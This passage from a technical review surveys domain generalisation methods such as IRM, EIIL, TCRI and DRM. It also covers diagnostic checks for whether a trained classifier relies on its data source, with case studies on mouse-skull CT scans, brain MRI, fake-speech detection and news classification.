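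On the original Colored MNIST, EIIL reached 68.4% in the test domain, compared with 65.5% for IRM using the recorded domains. On photographs of land birds and water birds, where the background usually matches the bird, EIIL's inferred domains raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%. Training with the true groups gave 84.6%.

EIIL did much worse on CMNIST+, where Guo and colleagues report 43.4% at ρ = 0.8, against 58.0% for IRMv1. They conclude that the recorded domains contain information EIIL can't replace. The reference model may be part of the cause. Creager and colleagues found that EIIL fails when ordinary training learns shape, because the inferred split then makes shape look unreliable. On CMNIST+, ordinary training seems to learn a mixture of shape and colour.

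Creager and colleagues show that putting each of the two classes in its own domain also maximises the violation of IRM's constraint. The inferred domain would then determine the class completely, as in the original breast MRI data.

Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024), in *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations*, train two feature extractors side by side. One should learn features that work everywhere, and the other should learn whatever else predicts the class. The loss in each domain is

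loss of a shared classifier on the general features + loss of that domain's own classifier on both sets + β × dependence between the two sets within each class

Target-conditioned representation independence (TCRI) assumes that stable and unstable features are independent once the class and domain are known. The second term of its objective leads the network to encode unstable features, and the third keeps them separate from the stable ones, using a kernel statistic to measure the dependence between them. At test time, the model uses only the stable features and the shared classifier.

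In the hardest Colored MNIST test, where the link between colour and class reverses, TCRI reached 45.1% accuracy, while ordinary training, IRM and four other methods stayed near 10%. Without the domain-specific classifiers, TCRI reached 27.7%. On a version of PACS in which artistic style predicted the class, TCRI's worst-domain accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 37.7% for the next best method.

But these shortcuts vary within each domain. A feature that records only the clinic is constant within each clinic, and a constant is independent of every other variable. TCRI's penalty compares features within one class and one domain, so it can't keep such a feature out of the general set. TCRI is therefore better suited to colours and backgrounds than to a pure domain shortcut.

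The third method, DRM, comes from *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It first trains a feature extractor to help, rather than hinder, a discriminator that predicts the domain given the class. The resulting features describe how the domains differ beyond the class. For each image in a training batch, DRM then finds the image of another class with the most similar features and adds it to the batch. An ill patient at clinic A would typically be paired with a healthy patient at clinic A, so recognising the clinic wouldn't help to tell them apart. DRM then trains a classifier on these pairs in the ordinary way.

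This resembles resampling the data, except that the groups come from learned features. It could so balance a factor that nobody recorded, such as the scanner, if that factor differs between the domains. It assumes that each example has a close match in another class. At clinic A, each healthy patient would have to be matched with about nine ill ones.

In the reversed Colored MNIST domain, DRM reached 69.7%, while none of 14 other methods exceeded 10.5%. One of the 14, which used a conditional discriminator, reached 10.2%. Conditional matching has little domain information to remove on this dataset, because colour agrees with the class in 90% of the images in one training domain and 80% in the other. Within a class, colour therefore gives only 0.014 bits of information about the domain, compared with 0.469 bits for the clinic. In a test with celebrity photographs, where wearing a hat was associated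 with having a beard or not, DRM's worst-domain accuracy was 61.0%, against 23.5% for the best alternative. On PACS, where the domains differ mainly in style, DRM scored 84.8%, slightly below ordinary training at 85.5%.

### IRM on text with equal class rates

IRM's failure on CMNIST+ doesn't mean that it fails everywhere. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (November 2026), Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues tested IRMv1 on book reviews, news articles and film plots. They froze the language model DistilBERT and trained only a linear classifier on its features. In one set of experiments, they inserted a particular word before common words such as "the" and "of". The inserted word agreed with the class 70% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other, and never in the test domain. In other experiments, a hidden common cause or a biased selection of examples created the shortcut.

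IRM beat ordinary training in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. The largest gain was for the inserted words in film plots, where accuracy rose from 14.7% to 72.8%. On data like the training data, where the shortcut still worked, IRM scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ordinary training. Even a small difference between the training domains was often enough for IRM to start reducing the model's reliance on the shortcut.

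They found similar gains with a naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in short biographies. They resampled the biographies so that gender matched the profession's typical gender 99% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, then reversed the association in the test. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, accuracy rose from 43.4% to 78.8%.

Actors' names inserted into film reviews were harder to handle, perhaps because the language model already associated the names with certain kinds of film. A mild penalty raised accuracy on a mixed test set from 73.9% to 74.5%. A penalty ten times stronger made the classifier much less sensitive to misleading names but lowered accuracy to 70.4%.

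In their main experiments, Grunenwald and colleagues kept the class proportions equal in every domain, so knowing the domain could not help predict the class. They explain that when the class produces the input, as a disease affects an X-ray, and class rates differ between domains, no single classifier is optimal in all of them, as with the clue at the two clinics. Their results therefore support IRM against shortcuts whose reliability varies between domains, but not against the domain shortcut itself. IRM also could not learn a new representation of the domain, because the features were frozen.

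### Anchoring images to language

Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, published in July, use no domain labels. They give each class a fixed target, or anchor, which is the representation that the language half of CLIP (a model trained to match images with captions) computes for a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". The image network learns to place each image near the anchor of its class. The loss is

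L_sem + β₁ L_align + β₂ L_comp

L_sem is the usual classification loss, with the similarity to each anchor as the score. L_align pulls the average feature of each class towards its anchor. L_comp rewards a long average vector, which requires the features of a class to point in nearly the same direction. The aim is to reduce I(F;X|Y), the information the features retain about the image beyond its class. It is at least as large as I(E;F|Y), so reducing it to zero would also satisfy conditional matching.

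With ResNet-50, a standard image network, the method averaged 75.4% over five benchmarks, compared with 68.3% for the next best methods. On images with unfamiliar backgrounds it reached 95.7%, compared with 82.6%. Much of the benefit comes from simply having fixed targets. On Office-Home, random anchors gave 76.6%, nearly as good as the 79.0% from language anchors, although the difference was much larger on DomainNet, which has 345 classes (36.4% with random anchors and 58.3% with language). Lyou and colleagues caution that some pretrained networks may have seen images similar to those in the test domains, but they still found a clear gain with a self-supervised network that they think is less likely to have done so.

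These benchmarks mostly test changes of style and background, and the method's terms could favour a strong domain shortcut. Suppose the network places each patient from the two clinics exactly on the anchor of the predicted diagnosis, and the two anchors are at right angles. For ill patients, the average vector has length √(0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.91 if predictions follow the clinic, but √(0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.79 if they follow the clue. L_comp therefore favours following the clinic, because the clinic predicts the class better in training.

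Li and colleagues' results also suggest that better pretrained features don't solve this problem. A simple classifier on the features of a large CLIP model averaged 98.4% on PACS but 52.5% on Colored MNIST, about the same as a small network with ordinary training.

### When a class comes from only one domain

Conditional matching compares examples of the same class across domains, which is impossible if all the ill patients come from clinic A. The MMD formula then has no second sample to compare. The discriminator version still runs but has no effect, because a patient's illness already identifies the clinic, whatever the representation contains. The mismatch I(E;F|Y) is zero even for a representation that encodes only the clinic.

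The penalty weakens well before that point. If 99% of patients at clinic A and 1% at clinic B were ill, a model that encoded only the clinic would have a loss of 0.056 nats and a mismatch of only 0.056. The weight on matching would have to exceed 9 before encoding the clue alone scored better than encoding the clinic alone, compared with 0.73 at the original rates. The MMD version doesn't weaken this way because it gives each class and pair of domains the same weight, but it has to estimate the distance from very few patients.

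If only some classes appear in several domains, matching those classes may still help with the others, provided the domain changes all classes in the same way. DREAM relied on this kind of assumption when it applied directions estimated from new classes to old ones.

### Invariance that stops at the training domains

Even perfect feature matching across the training domains gives little assurance about a new domain. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan et al., 2022) proves that a model makes no errors on new domains if it makes none in training and its features have the same distribution within each class across the training and new domains. This is because the classifier already labels features from those distributions correctly. But nobody can check during training whether the features will match in a new domain.

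One test used digits with a different set of colours for each domain. All the methods, including ordinary training, made the training domains indistinguishable, but new domains usually remained easy to recognise, and the error on them usually exceeded 80%. The exception was a method with a kernel penalty on domain information. At one penalty weight, the invariance extended to the new domains and the error fell to 9%, but a larger weight destroyed information about the class.

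On Camelyon17, features became more invariant across hospitals during training, but the classes in the new hospitals became harder to separate. Freezing a network pretrained on ordinary photographs and training only the classifier reduced the error at the test hospital from 28.7% to 7.0%, even though the hospitals were still clearly distinguishable from the frozen features. Galstyan and colleagues conclude that invariance is neither necessary nor sufficient for good results on new domains.

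### Choosing a model without rewarding the shortcut

Every method above has settings to choose, and the usual way of choosing them can undo the method's benefits. Developers normally set aside some training examples and keep the model that does best on them. On examples set aside from the two clinics, a model using the shortcut would score 90% and one using the real clue would score 75%, so developers would keep the model that uses the shortcut.

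DRM's pairing method can balance the validation data as well as the training data. In the reversed Colored MNIST domain, Li and colleagues found that balancing only the validation data raised accuracy from 10.0% to 30.7% for ordinary training and from 10.2% to 40.1% for IRM. Balancing the training batches too raised accuracy to 69.7% for ordinary training and 67.6% for IRM. Poor model selection had therefore hidden some of IRM's benefit, though balanced batches mattered more.

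If developers know the domain and class of each validation example, they can use worst-group accuracy, which is 0% for a model that relies on the shortcut and 75% for one that relies on the clue. They need enough validation examples of every class in every domain.

Another option is to reserve a whole domain for validation. Across training runs on the coloured digits, Galstyan and colleagues found correlations of 0.31 to 0.98 between accuracy on validation domains and on test domains, depending on the method. On Camelyon17 they found essentially no correlation, so accuracy at a single reserved hospital can be a poor predictor of accuracy at another. The reserved domain should also not share the training association between scanner and illness, since another clinic with clinic A's scanner, where 90% of patients are ill, would again favour the shortcut.

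Salaudeen and Koyejo instead selected models by checking TCRI's independence condition on held-out training examples. This gave the 45.1% reported above, while selecting with test-domain data gave 65.7%. Published results that use test-domain data for selection can therefore greatly overstate what a developer would achieve.

A sensible procedure is to reject settings with low worst-group accuracy, compare the remaining models on several reserved domains with different class rates, and leave the test domain until the end. Which training method to try first depends mainly on how the classes and domains overlap:

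| Overlap between classes and domains | Remedy to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Every class is equally common in every domain, but another feature's link to the class varies | IRM or balanced batches | The link may vary too little between the training domains |
| Every class occurs in every domain, at different rates | Resampling, worst-group training, or conditional matching with IRM | The rare groups may be too small |
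| Some classes occur in several domains, others in only one | Conditional matching on the shared classes, and new examples of the others | The domain may affect the unshared classes differently |
| Each class occurs in only one domain | New or edited examples that break the link | Edited examples may contain traces of their own |
| Classes are spread evenly, but new domains look different | Language anchors or frozen pretrained features | Neither helps if the domain predicts the class |
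| Unknown, because nobody recorded the domains | Inferred domains, if an ordinary model clearly relies on the shortcut | The inferred split may make the real clue look unreliable |

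## How can one tell whether a trained model relies on the domain?

Linear probes can show that a network stores the domain, but not that its predictions depend on it. A high score on pooled data doesn't rule out reliance on the domain, because the domain shortcut can also produce a high score. Schuler and Schuler assembled six checks that need only a model's predictions and a record of where each sample came from. They tried these checks on two mouse-skull classifiers that had looked sound by the usual standards.

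### Two convincing classifiers

The data were 5,814 CT scans of adult mouse skulls from 23 studies. Some studies included both mutants and controls, which are non-mutant mice used for comparison. Others included only mutants, and four surveys of natural variation between strains included only non-mutants. One network learned to tell mutants from controls, and a second learned to identify a mutant's altered gene or genetic element from 16 labels. Schuler and Schuler split the scans at random, so most test mice came from studies and strains that were also in the training data.

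The first network correctly classified 87.2% of 422 test scans, with an AUC of 0.927, and the second correctly classified 84.8% of 132. Even the second network's mistakes looked sensible, since six of the 20 confused one member of the Sprouty gene family with another and five confused labels linked to a single regulatory region of DNA. A biologist could easily have concluded that the network had learned how related mutations shape the skull.

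### What the source alone predicts

The first check is to tabulate class against source. In one mouse dataset, each of the 16 gene labels came from only one study, and six were the only label in their study. Controls and mutants overlapped more across studies, but the four strain surveys supplied 78% of the controls, and knowing the study removed 59% of the uncertainty about whether a mouse was a mutant. Such a table shows how much a model could gain by recognising the study, but not whether the model does so or whether the association between class and study comes from the scanners, the breeding or the strains.

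The second check is to train a classifier on the recorded provenance alone, without images. Given only the study's name, a simple classifier separated mutants from controls with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 0.874, compared with 0.872 for the network. For the gene labels, a classifier given six recorded fields, including study, strain and sex, was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the network.

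Comparing a network with these baselines is more informative than comparing it with chance, but matching a baseline doesn't prove that the network uses the study. The study and the skull predict the same labels in the pooled data, so accuracy on that data can't show which one the network relies on. Beating the baseline doesn't prove that the network learned the task either, because a scan may contain unrecorded information about its origin. In this collection, for example, nobody had recorded which of three scanners produced each scan.

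Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, ran a similar baseline on a popular collection of brain MRI scans, in which the images with tumours and those without came largely from different sources. The researchers trained a decision-tree model on features that contain no anatomy, such as image dimensions, file size and JPEG compression settings. The model classified images as tumour or no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. Eight of the nine networks they tested scored between 0.965 and 0.989, and the ninth, a small custom network, scored 0.830.

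The networks received only pixels resized to a common grid, so they couldn't have read the file information, but they could have used visible traces of the same processing, such as blur from resizing. Vangala and colleagues therefore call the result "parity of information, not of mechanism".

They also found that the baseline has to use the same test set as the networks. On a collection of chest X-rays, the file features reached 0.992 in cross-validation within the training data but only 0.496 on the official test set. A network could still learn that shortcut in training, but doing so wouldn't raise its test score.

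Removing near copies of training images from the test set may not reveal that a model relies on the domain. In the brain collection, 28.8% of the test images had a near copy in the training set. When Vangala and colleagues removed these test images, the networks' average balanced accuracy at distinguishing three tumour types and no tumour rose by about a point. The removal did not break the link between source and diagnosis.

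### Comparing samples from the same source

The third check is to compare samples within a source, where recognising the source can't help. The first mouse network did badly on this check. In studies that included mutants, it mislabelled 68% of the controls as mutants (36 of 53), compared with 4% of the controls in the strain surveys (7 of 158). It mislabelled every control from the studies with mutants that was bred from the common laboratory strain C57BL/6J.

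The AUC was 0.992 on the scans from the strain surveys and the mutant-only studies, where the study determines the answer. On the nine studies with both classes in the test set, it was 0.729. Even that figure comes mostly from comparing mice in different studies. Within the three studies that had more than five test controls, the AUC was 0.85, 0.77 and 0.59.

An AUC above 0.5 within a source shows that the model's scores contain some information beyond the source, but not that this information changes any decision. At the two clinics, for example, the model that combines the clinic with the real clue has an AUC of 0.75 within each clinic, although the clue never changes its diagnoses. Accuracy for each class within each source shows whether the extra information affects decisions. Adjusting the mouse network's threshold wouldn't have helped, because correctly classifying 90% of the within-study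 controls in the validation data required a threshold of exactly 1.0.

Within-source results are also ambiguous. Mutants and controls from one study may differ in sex, exact age or scanning session, and a model can use those differences to tell them apart without recognising the mutation's effect on the skull.

### Reading the errors

The fourth check is whether predictions stay within the sample's own source. Of the 132 gene predictions, 130 were labels from the right study, and on average the network gave such labels 98.8% of its probability. Recalibrating its confidence lowered that share to 89.1% without changing any prediction. But a network that recognised every mutation perfectly would also stay within the right study. The check is most useful for finding errors that cross between studies, where relying on the study and recognising the mutation would lead to different predictions,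 and there were only two such errors.

The fifth check compares the network's errors with the labels available from each source. In 18 of the 20 errors, the network predicted another label from the same study and strain. If it had picked each wrong label at random from the other 15, about 2.2 of the errors would have stayed within the same study and strain. Eight of the 120 pairs of labels share a study and strain. The network confused the labels in all eight of those pairs and in two of the other 112.

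This explains why the biologically plausible errors were misleading. Laboratories tend to study related conditions together. One study had bred mutations in three Sprouty genes onto the same strains to compare them, and a single research group had produced the three labels from the regulatory region. A model that recognises the laboratory and then guesses will therefore confuse related conditions, just as a model that has learned real similarities between skulls would. The fifth check shows that the error pattern isn't evidence that the model used biology, but it doesn't rule out that it did.

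The sixth check is whether the details of the model's errors recur in another split of the data. On the test set, the network often mistook the gene *Spry4* for the other two Sprouty genes. On the validation set, it had the most trouble with *Spry2* instead. The direction of the confusion between *Hdac9* and *Twist1* also reversed. Twelve of the 16 labels had fewer than ten test mice, so these asymmetries were probably noise. Even a pattern that recurred would need confirmation in data from other studies, because both sets came from the same studies.

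A classifier that was older and much simpler than the network failed in a similar way. Schuler and Schuler gave it only the positions of 94 landmarks on the skull, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.829 overall but fell close to chance on the studies that included both classes. Landmark positions contain no information about image brightness, so differences in skull shape between strains may be enough to create the shortcut.

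### Holding out whole sources

To test how well the network could classify mice without the shortcut, Schuler and Schuler built a smaller dataset of 924 mice with equal numbers of mutants and controls in each combination of study, strain, life phase and sex. These variables could therefore no longer predict the class. They retrained the network three times. Its average AUC within the matched groups was 0.77 to 0.79, compared with 0.72 for the best landmark classifier, but the difference was too uncertain to show which was better.

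They then tested on each of the seven studies in turn after training on the other six. The network's mean AUC was 0.63 to 0.65, no better than the best of the simple classifiers. It did no better than chance on the one study in which the mutants had larger skulls than the controls. In the other studies, the mutants' skulls were smaller or similar in size.

Poor transfer doesn't prove that the network used a shortcut. Mutations in different genes can change the skull in different ways, so there may be no common sign of a mutant for a model to learn.

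This procedure, called *leave-one-domain-out* evaluation, is the most direct test of transfer, but it has to leave out classes that occur in only one domain. Lee and Benes (2026), in *Three LiDARs, Twenty-Five Datasets*, faced this problem with laser scans of trees. Of the 33 species in their 25 datasets, 18 occurred in only one. They held out groups of datasets and scored only species that still had training examples elsewhere. On the eight species with enough data, they compared a random split with the held-out test for the same trees:

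| Measure | Random split | Dataset held out for that species |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight species' accuracies | 82% | 36% |
| Accuracy over all 5,566 trees | 95% | 60% |

In one round of the experiment, removing trees at random gave 94% accuracy, while removing the same number as whole groups gave 45%, so having fewer training examples doesn't explain the drop.

The design exaggerates the drop a little. Species found only in a held-out dataset stayed in the training data, so a model that recognised the dataset would tend to predict the wrong species. Removing the datasets completely reduced the drop from 42 points to 37. Ordinary domain shift probably accounts for part of the remaining 37 points, but holding out datasets can't show how much. For example, accuracy on one dataset's beech trees fell from 90% to 7% when the training data still had 1,647 beeches but none scanned from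 the air.

### Changing the suspected cue

An intervention tests more directly whether a suspected cue affects the model's output. The researcher changes the cue, holds everything else fixed and measures how the output changes. Swapping the cameras in the robot experiments was one such test.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) defines a useful measure for models that read a record of several steps and judge which step contains an error. Suppose a cue, such as being the last step with any reasoning, points to the step that the model chose. The researcher edits the record so that the cue points elsewhere but the error stays put. The *following rate* is

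P(the new answer is the newly cued step | the old answer was the old cued step, and the cue moved)

A rate near 1 means the model tracks the cue. A low rate doesn't show that the model ignores the cue, because moving the cue may cause errors without shifting the model's predictions to the new position. The paper therefore also measures the change in accuracy and compares it with the change for a predictor that has no access to the cue.

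Rubio and colleagues applied an intervention to detectors of fake speech. In their main training set, genuine and fake clips differed in how much silence surrounded the speech. They added four seconds of silence or noise to test clips, reasoning that this leaves the marks of synthesis in the speech itself intact. They measured the change in a detection cost, which combines missed fakes and false alarms:

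(cost after the change − cost before) / cost before

Some detectors had trained with random trimming of the silence, as part of a wider set of augmentations, and others had not. The results for noise added before the speech were:

| Training | Original cost | Noise added to fake clips only | Noise added to all clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 data, no trimming | 0.004 | +65.95 | +65.29 |
| 2019 data, with trimming | 0.203 | +0.42 | −0.10 |
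| More data, no trimming | 0.006 | +18.83 | +18.39 |
| More data, with trimming | 0.261 | −0.27 | +2.47 |

The first detector clearly depended on the stretch before the speech. Adding a second training set reduced this dependence but left much of it, because the new data had a similar imbalance.

The ratios make the trimmed detectors look better than they were. Noise before the fake clips raised the first detector's cost from 0.004 to about 0.27, and the second's from 0.20 to 0.29. The second was much less sensitive to the change, but it wasn't more accurate afterwards. An intervention can also introduce a new cue as well as disturb the old one, which seems to have happened in the last row. Noise on fake clips alone slightly helped this detector, while noise on all clips more than tripled its cost, so it apparently treated noise as a sign that a clip was fake.

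Other changes helped separate the shortcut from ordinary domain shift. A mobile-phone codec raised the first two detectors' costs by similar proportions, 0.81 and 0.68, as expected from a general loss of sound quality. Removing all sound below 2 kHz from every clip also harmed all the detectors, but that result is ambiguous because the cut may delete real marks of synthesis.

A provenance baseline measures how well metadata predicts a model's outputs, but an intervention is needed to test whether those outputs depend on the evidence. In *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, Shao (2026) built a set of questions on which swapping the supporting evidence between questions had no effect on the outputs, even though metadata predicted them only moderately well. The outputs therefore didn't depend on the evidence.

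Testing one cue at a time can miss a shortcut that is spread across the whole input. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines a well-known news dataset in which every genuine article comes from Reuters and every fake one from other outlets. The topic field alone separated the classes perfectly. Removing that field, the Reuters tag and duplicate articles lowered a text classifier's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) only from 0.994 to 0.981. A classifier retrained after the thousand most predictive words were also deleted still scored 0.926. The publishers' house styles differ in so many small ways that no short list of edits would expose the shortcut.

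### Shuffling labels within a source

Another approach estimates how much a learning method could achieve from the source alone. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018), in *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*, describe the procedure for any recorded variable that might mislead a model. With the source as that variable, the steps are:

1. Shuffle the class labels among the samples from each source, separately in the training and test data.
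2. Train a new model on the shuffled training data and score it on the shuffled test data.
3. Repeat this many times and compare the scores with the score on the real labels.

Shuffling the labels within each source keeps its class rates but breaks any other link between a sample and its label. At clinic A, 90% of the labels would still be "ill", and a model that predicted from the clinic alone would still be 90% accurate.

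Chaibub Neto and colleagues tried this on a classifier that detected Parkinson's disease from phone recordings of people walking, with age and sex as the misleading variables. The AUC was above 0.81 on the real labels and about 0.7 on the shuffled ones, so age and sex alone could account for much of the performance. Their corrected estimate of the disease signal was about 0.66. When they matched patients and controls by age and sex, the AUC on shuffled labels fell to about 0.5, which suggests that the matching worked. Reweighting the data also lowered it, but not all the way to 0.5.

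A model can get a high shuffled score even when the input doesn't improperly reveal the source. *Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (2019) argues that shuffled labels still partly follow the true ones when the class rates are uneven. At the two clinics, 82% of patients would keep their original label on average. Suppose the images contained the real clue and no trace of the scanner. Because the clue points to illness more often at clinic A, it would still predict 66% of the shuffled labels correctly, and the test would give a false positive.

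*Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling* (Spisak, 2021) offers a test that needs no retraining. It keeps the model's predictions fixed and shuffles the source labels in a way that preserves their relation to the class. If the real source labels explain the predictions better than the shuffled ones do, the predictions depend on the source even among samples of the same class. In the two-clinic example, a model that relies on the domain shortcut would fail this test, while one that relies on the real clue would pass.

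Spisak applied the test to a model that predicts autism from brain scans made at many centres. The centre explained 1.9% of the variation in diagnosis but 16.9% of the variation in the predictions, and the test showed clear dependence on the centre (p < 0.0001). A companion test, which shuffles the diagnoses instead, showed that the centre couldn't account for all of the model's performance. Two methods of correcting the data reduced the centre's share to 4–5% and improved the predictions, although some dependence remained (p = 0.04 and 0.009). Such dependence isn't necessarily a shortcut, because a model that had learned only the disease would also give higher scores to patients at a centre that treats more severe cases.

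Both kinds of shuffling need classes and sources to overlap. If every patient at a clinic is ill, shuffling the diagnoses there leaves the data and the scores unchanged. The same is true of shuffling the clinics among ill patients if they all come from one clinic. Schuler and Schuler therefore begin with the table of class against source.

### Matching the test to the claim

A test can be right for one claim and useless for another:

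| Claim | Suitable test | What the data must contain |
|---|---|---|
| The model works on new samples from the same sources | Random split, keeping each patient's samples together | Samples from every source in both training and test sets |
| The model detects the intended feature | Comparison within sources, with recorded background matched, and interventions on suspected cues | At least two classes in a source |
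| The model works on new sources | Holding out whole sources | Each class in at least two sources |

In the brain-tumour collection, Vangala and colleagues could trace 201 of the 1,600 test images to a patient, and 95.5% of those came from patients who also appeared in the training set. Testing on a random split of such images gives little evidence of how well a model would perform on new patients, even at the same hospital.

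For the third claim, the held-out source must be one the model did not see in training. Researchers sometimes train on this brain collection and use a second one, SARTAJ, as an external test, but 82.9% of SARTAJ's images are also in the first collection. Splitting by date cannot replace splitting by source. Verma trained on older news and tested on newer news, and performance hardly changed because the publishers had kept their house styles.

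### When each class comes from one source

If clinic A had sent only ill patients and clinic B only healthy ones, no analysis of a model's answers on the pooled data could show whether it relied on the clinic or the disease. The table and the provenance baseline would reveal the problem, but other checks would not resolve it. Each clinic would have only one class, so a comparison within a clinic could not test whether the model distinguishes ill patients from healthy ones, and holding out a clinic would remove a class from training.

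If altering the scanner's mark changes the model's diagnosis, that is good evidence of a shortcut. An unchanged diagnosis is much weaker evidence against one, since the model might rely on a difference between the clinics that nobody thought to alter.

Only data from other sources can show whether a model relies on the domain, and even those results can be hard to interpret. Verma took three models trained on the news collection and tested them on a separate set of fact-checked political statements. Their AUCs were 0.54 to 0.57, close to chance, as one would expect if they had learned to recognise publishers. But the statements averaged 18 words and the articles 415, so the models might have done poorly on such short texts anyway. A cleaner test would use articles of ordinary length from new publishers that had each printed both true and false stories.

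The gene labels were slightly less of a problem, because two of the studies had several labels each. Within those studies, the network generally did better than always guessing the most common label, though it couldn't tell *Isl1* and *Msx1* apart. Six labels were each the only one in their study, so no such comparison was possible for them. Schuler and Schuler recommend that each laboratory deposit about as many controls as cases and record the scanning batch. They also recommend that curators publish the table of class against source with the data, before anyone trains a model on it.
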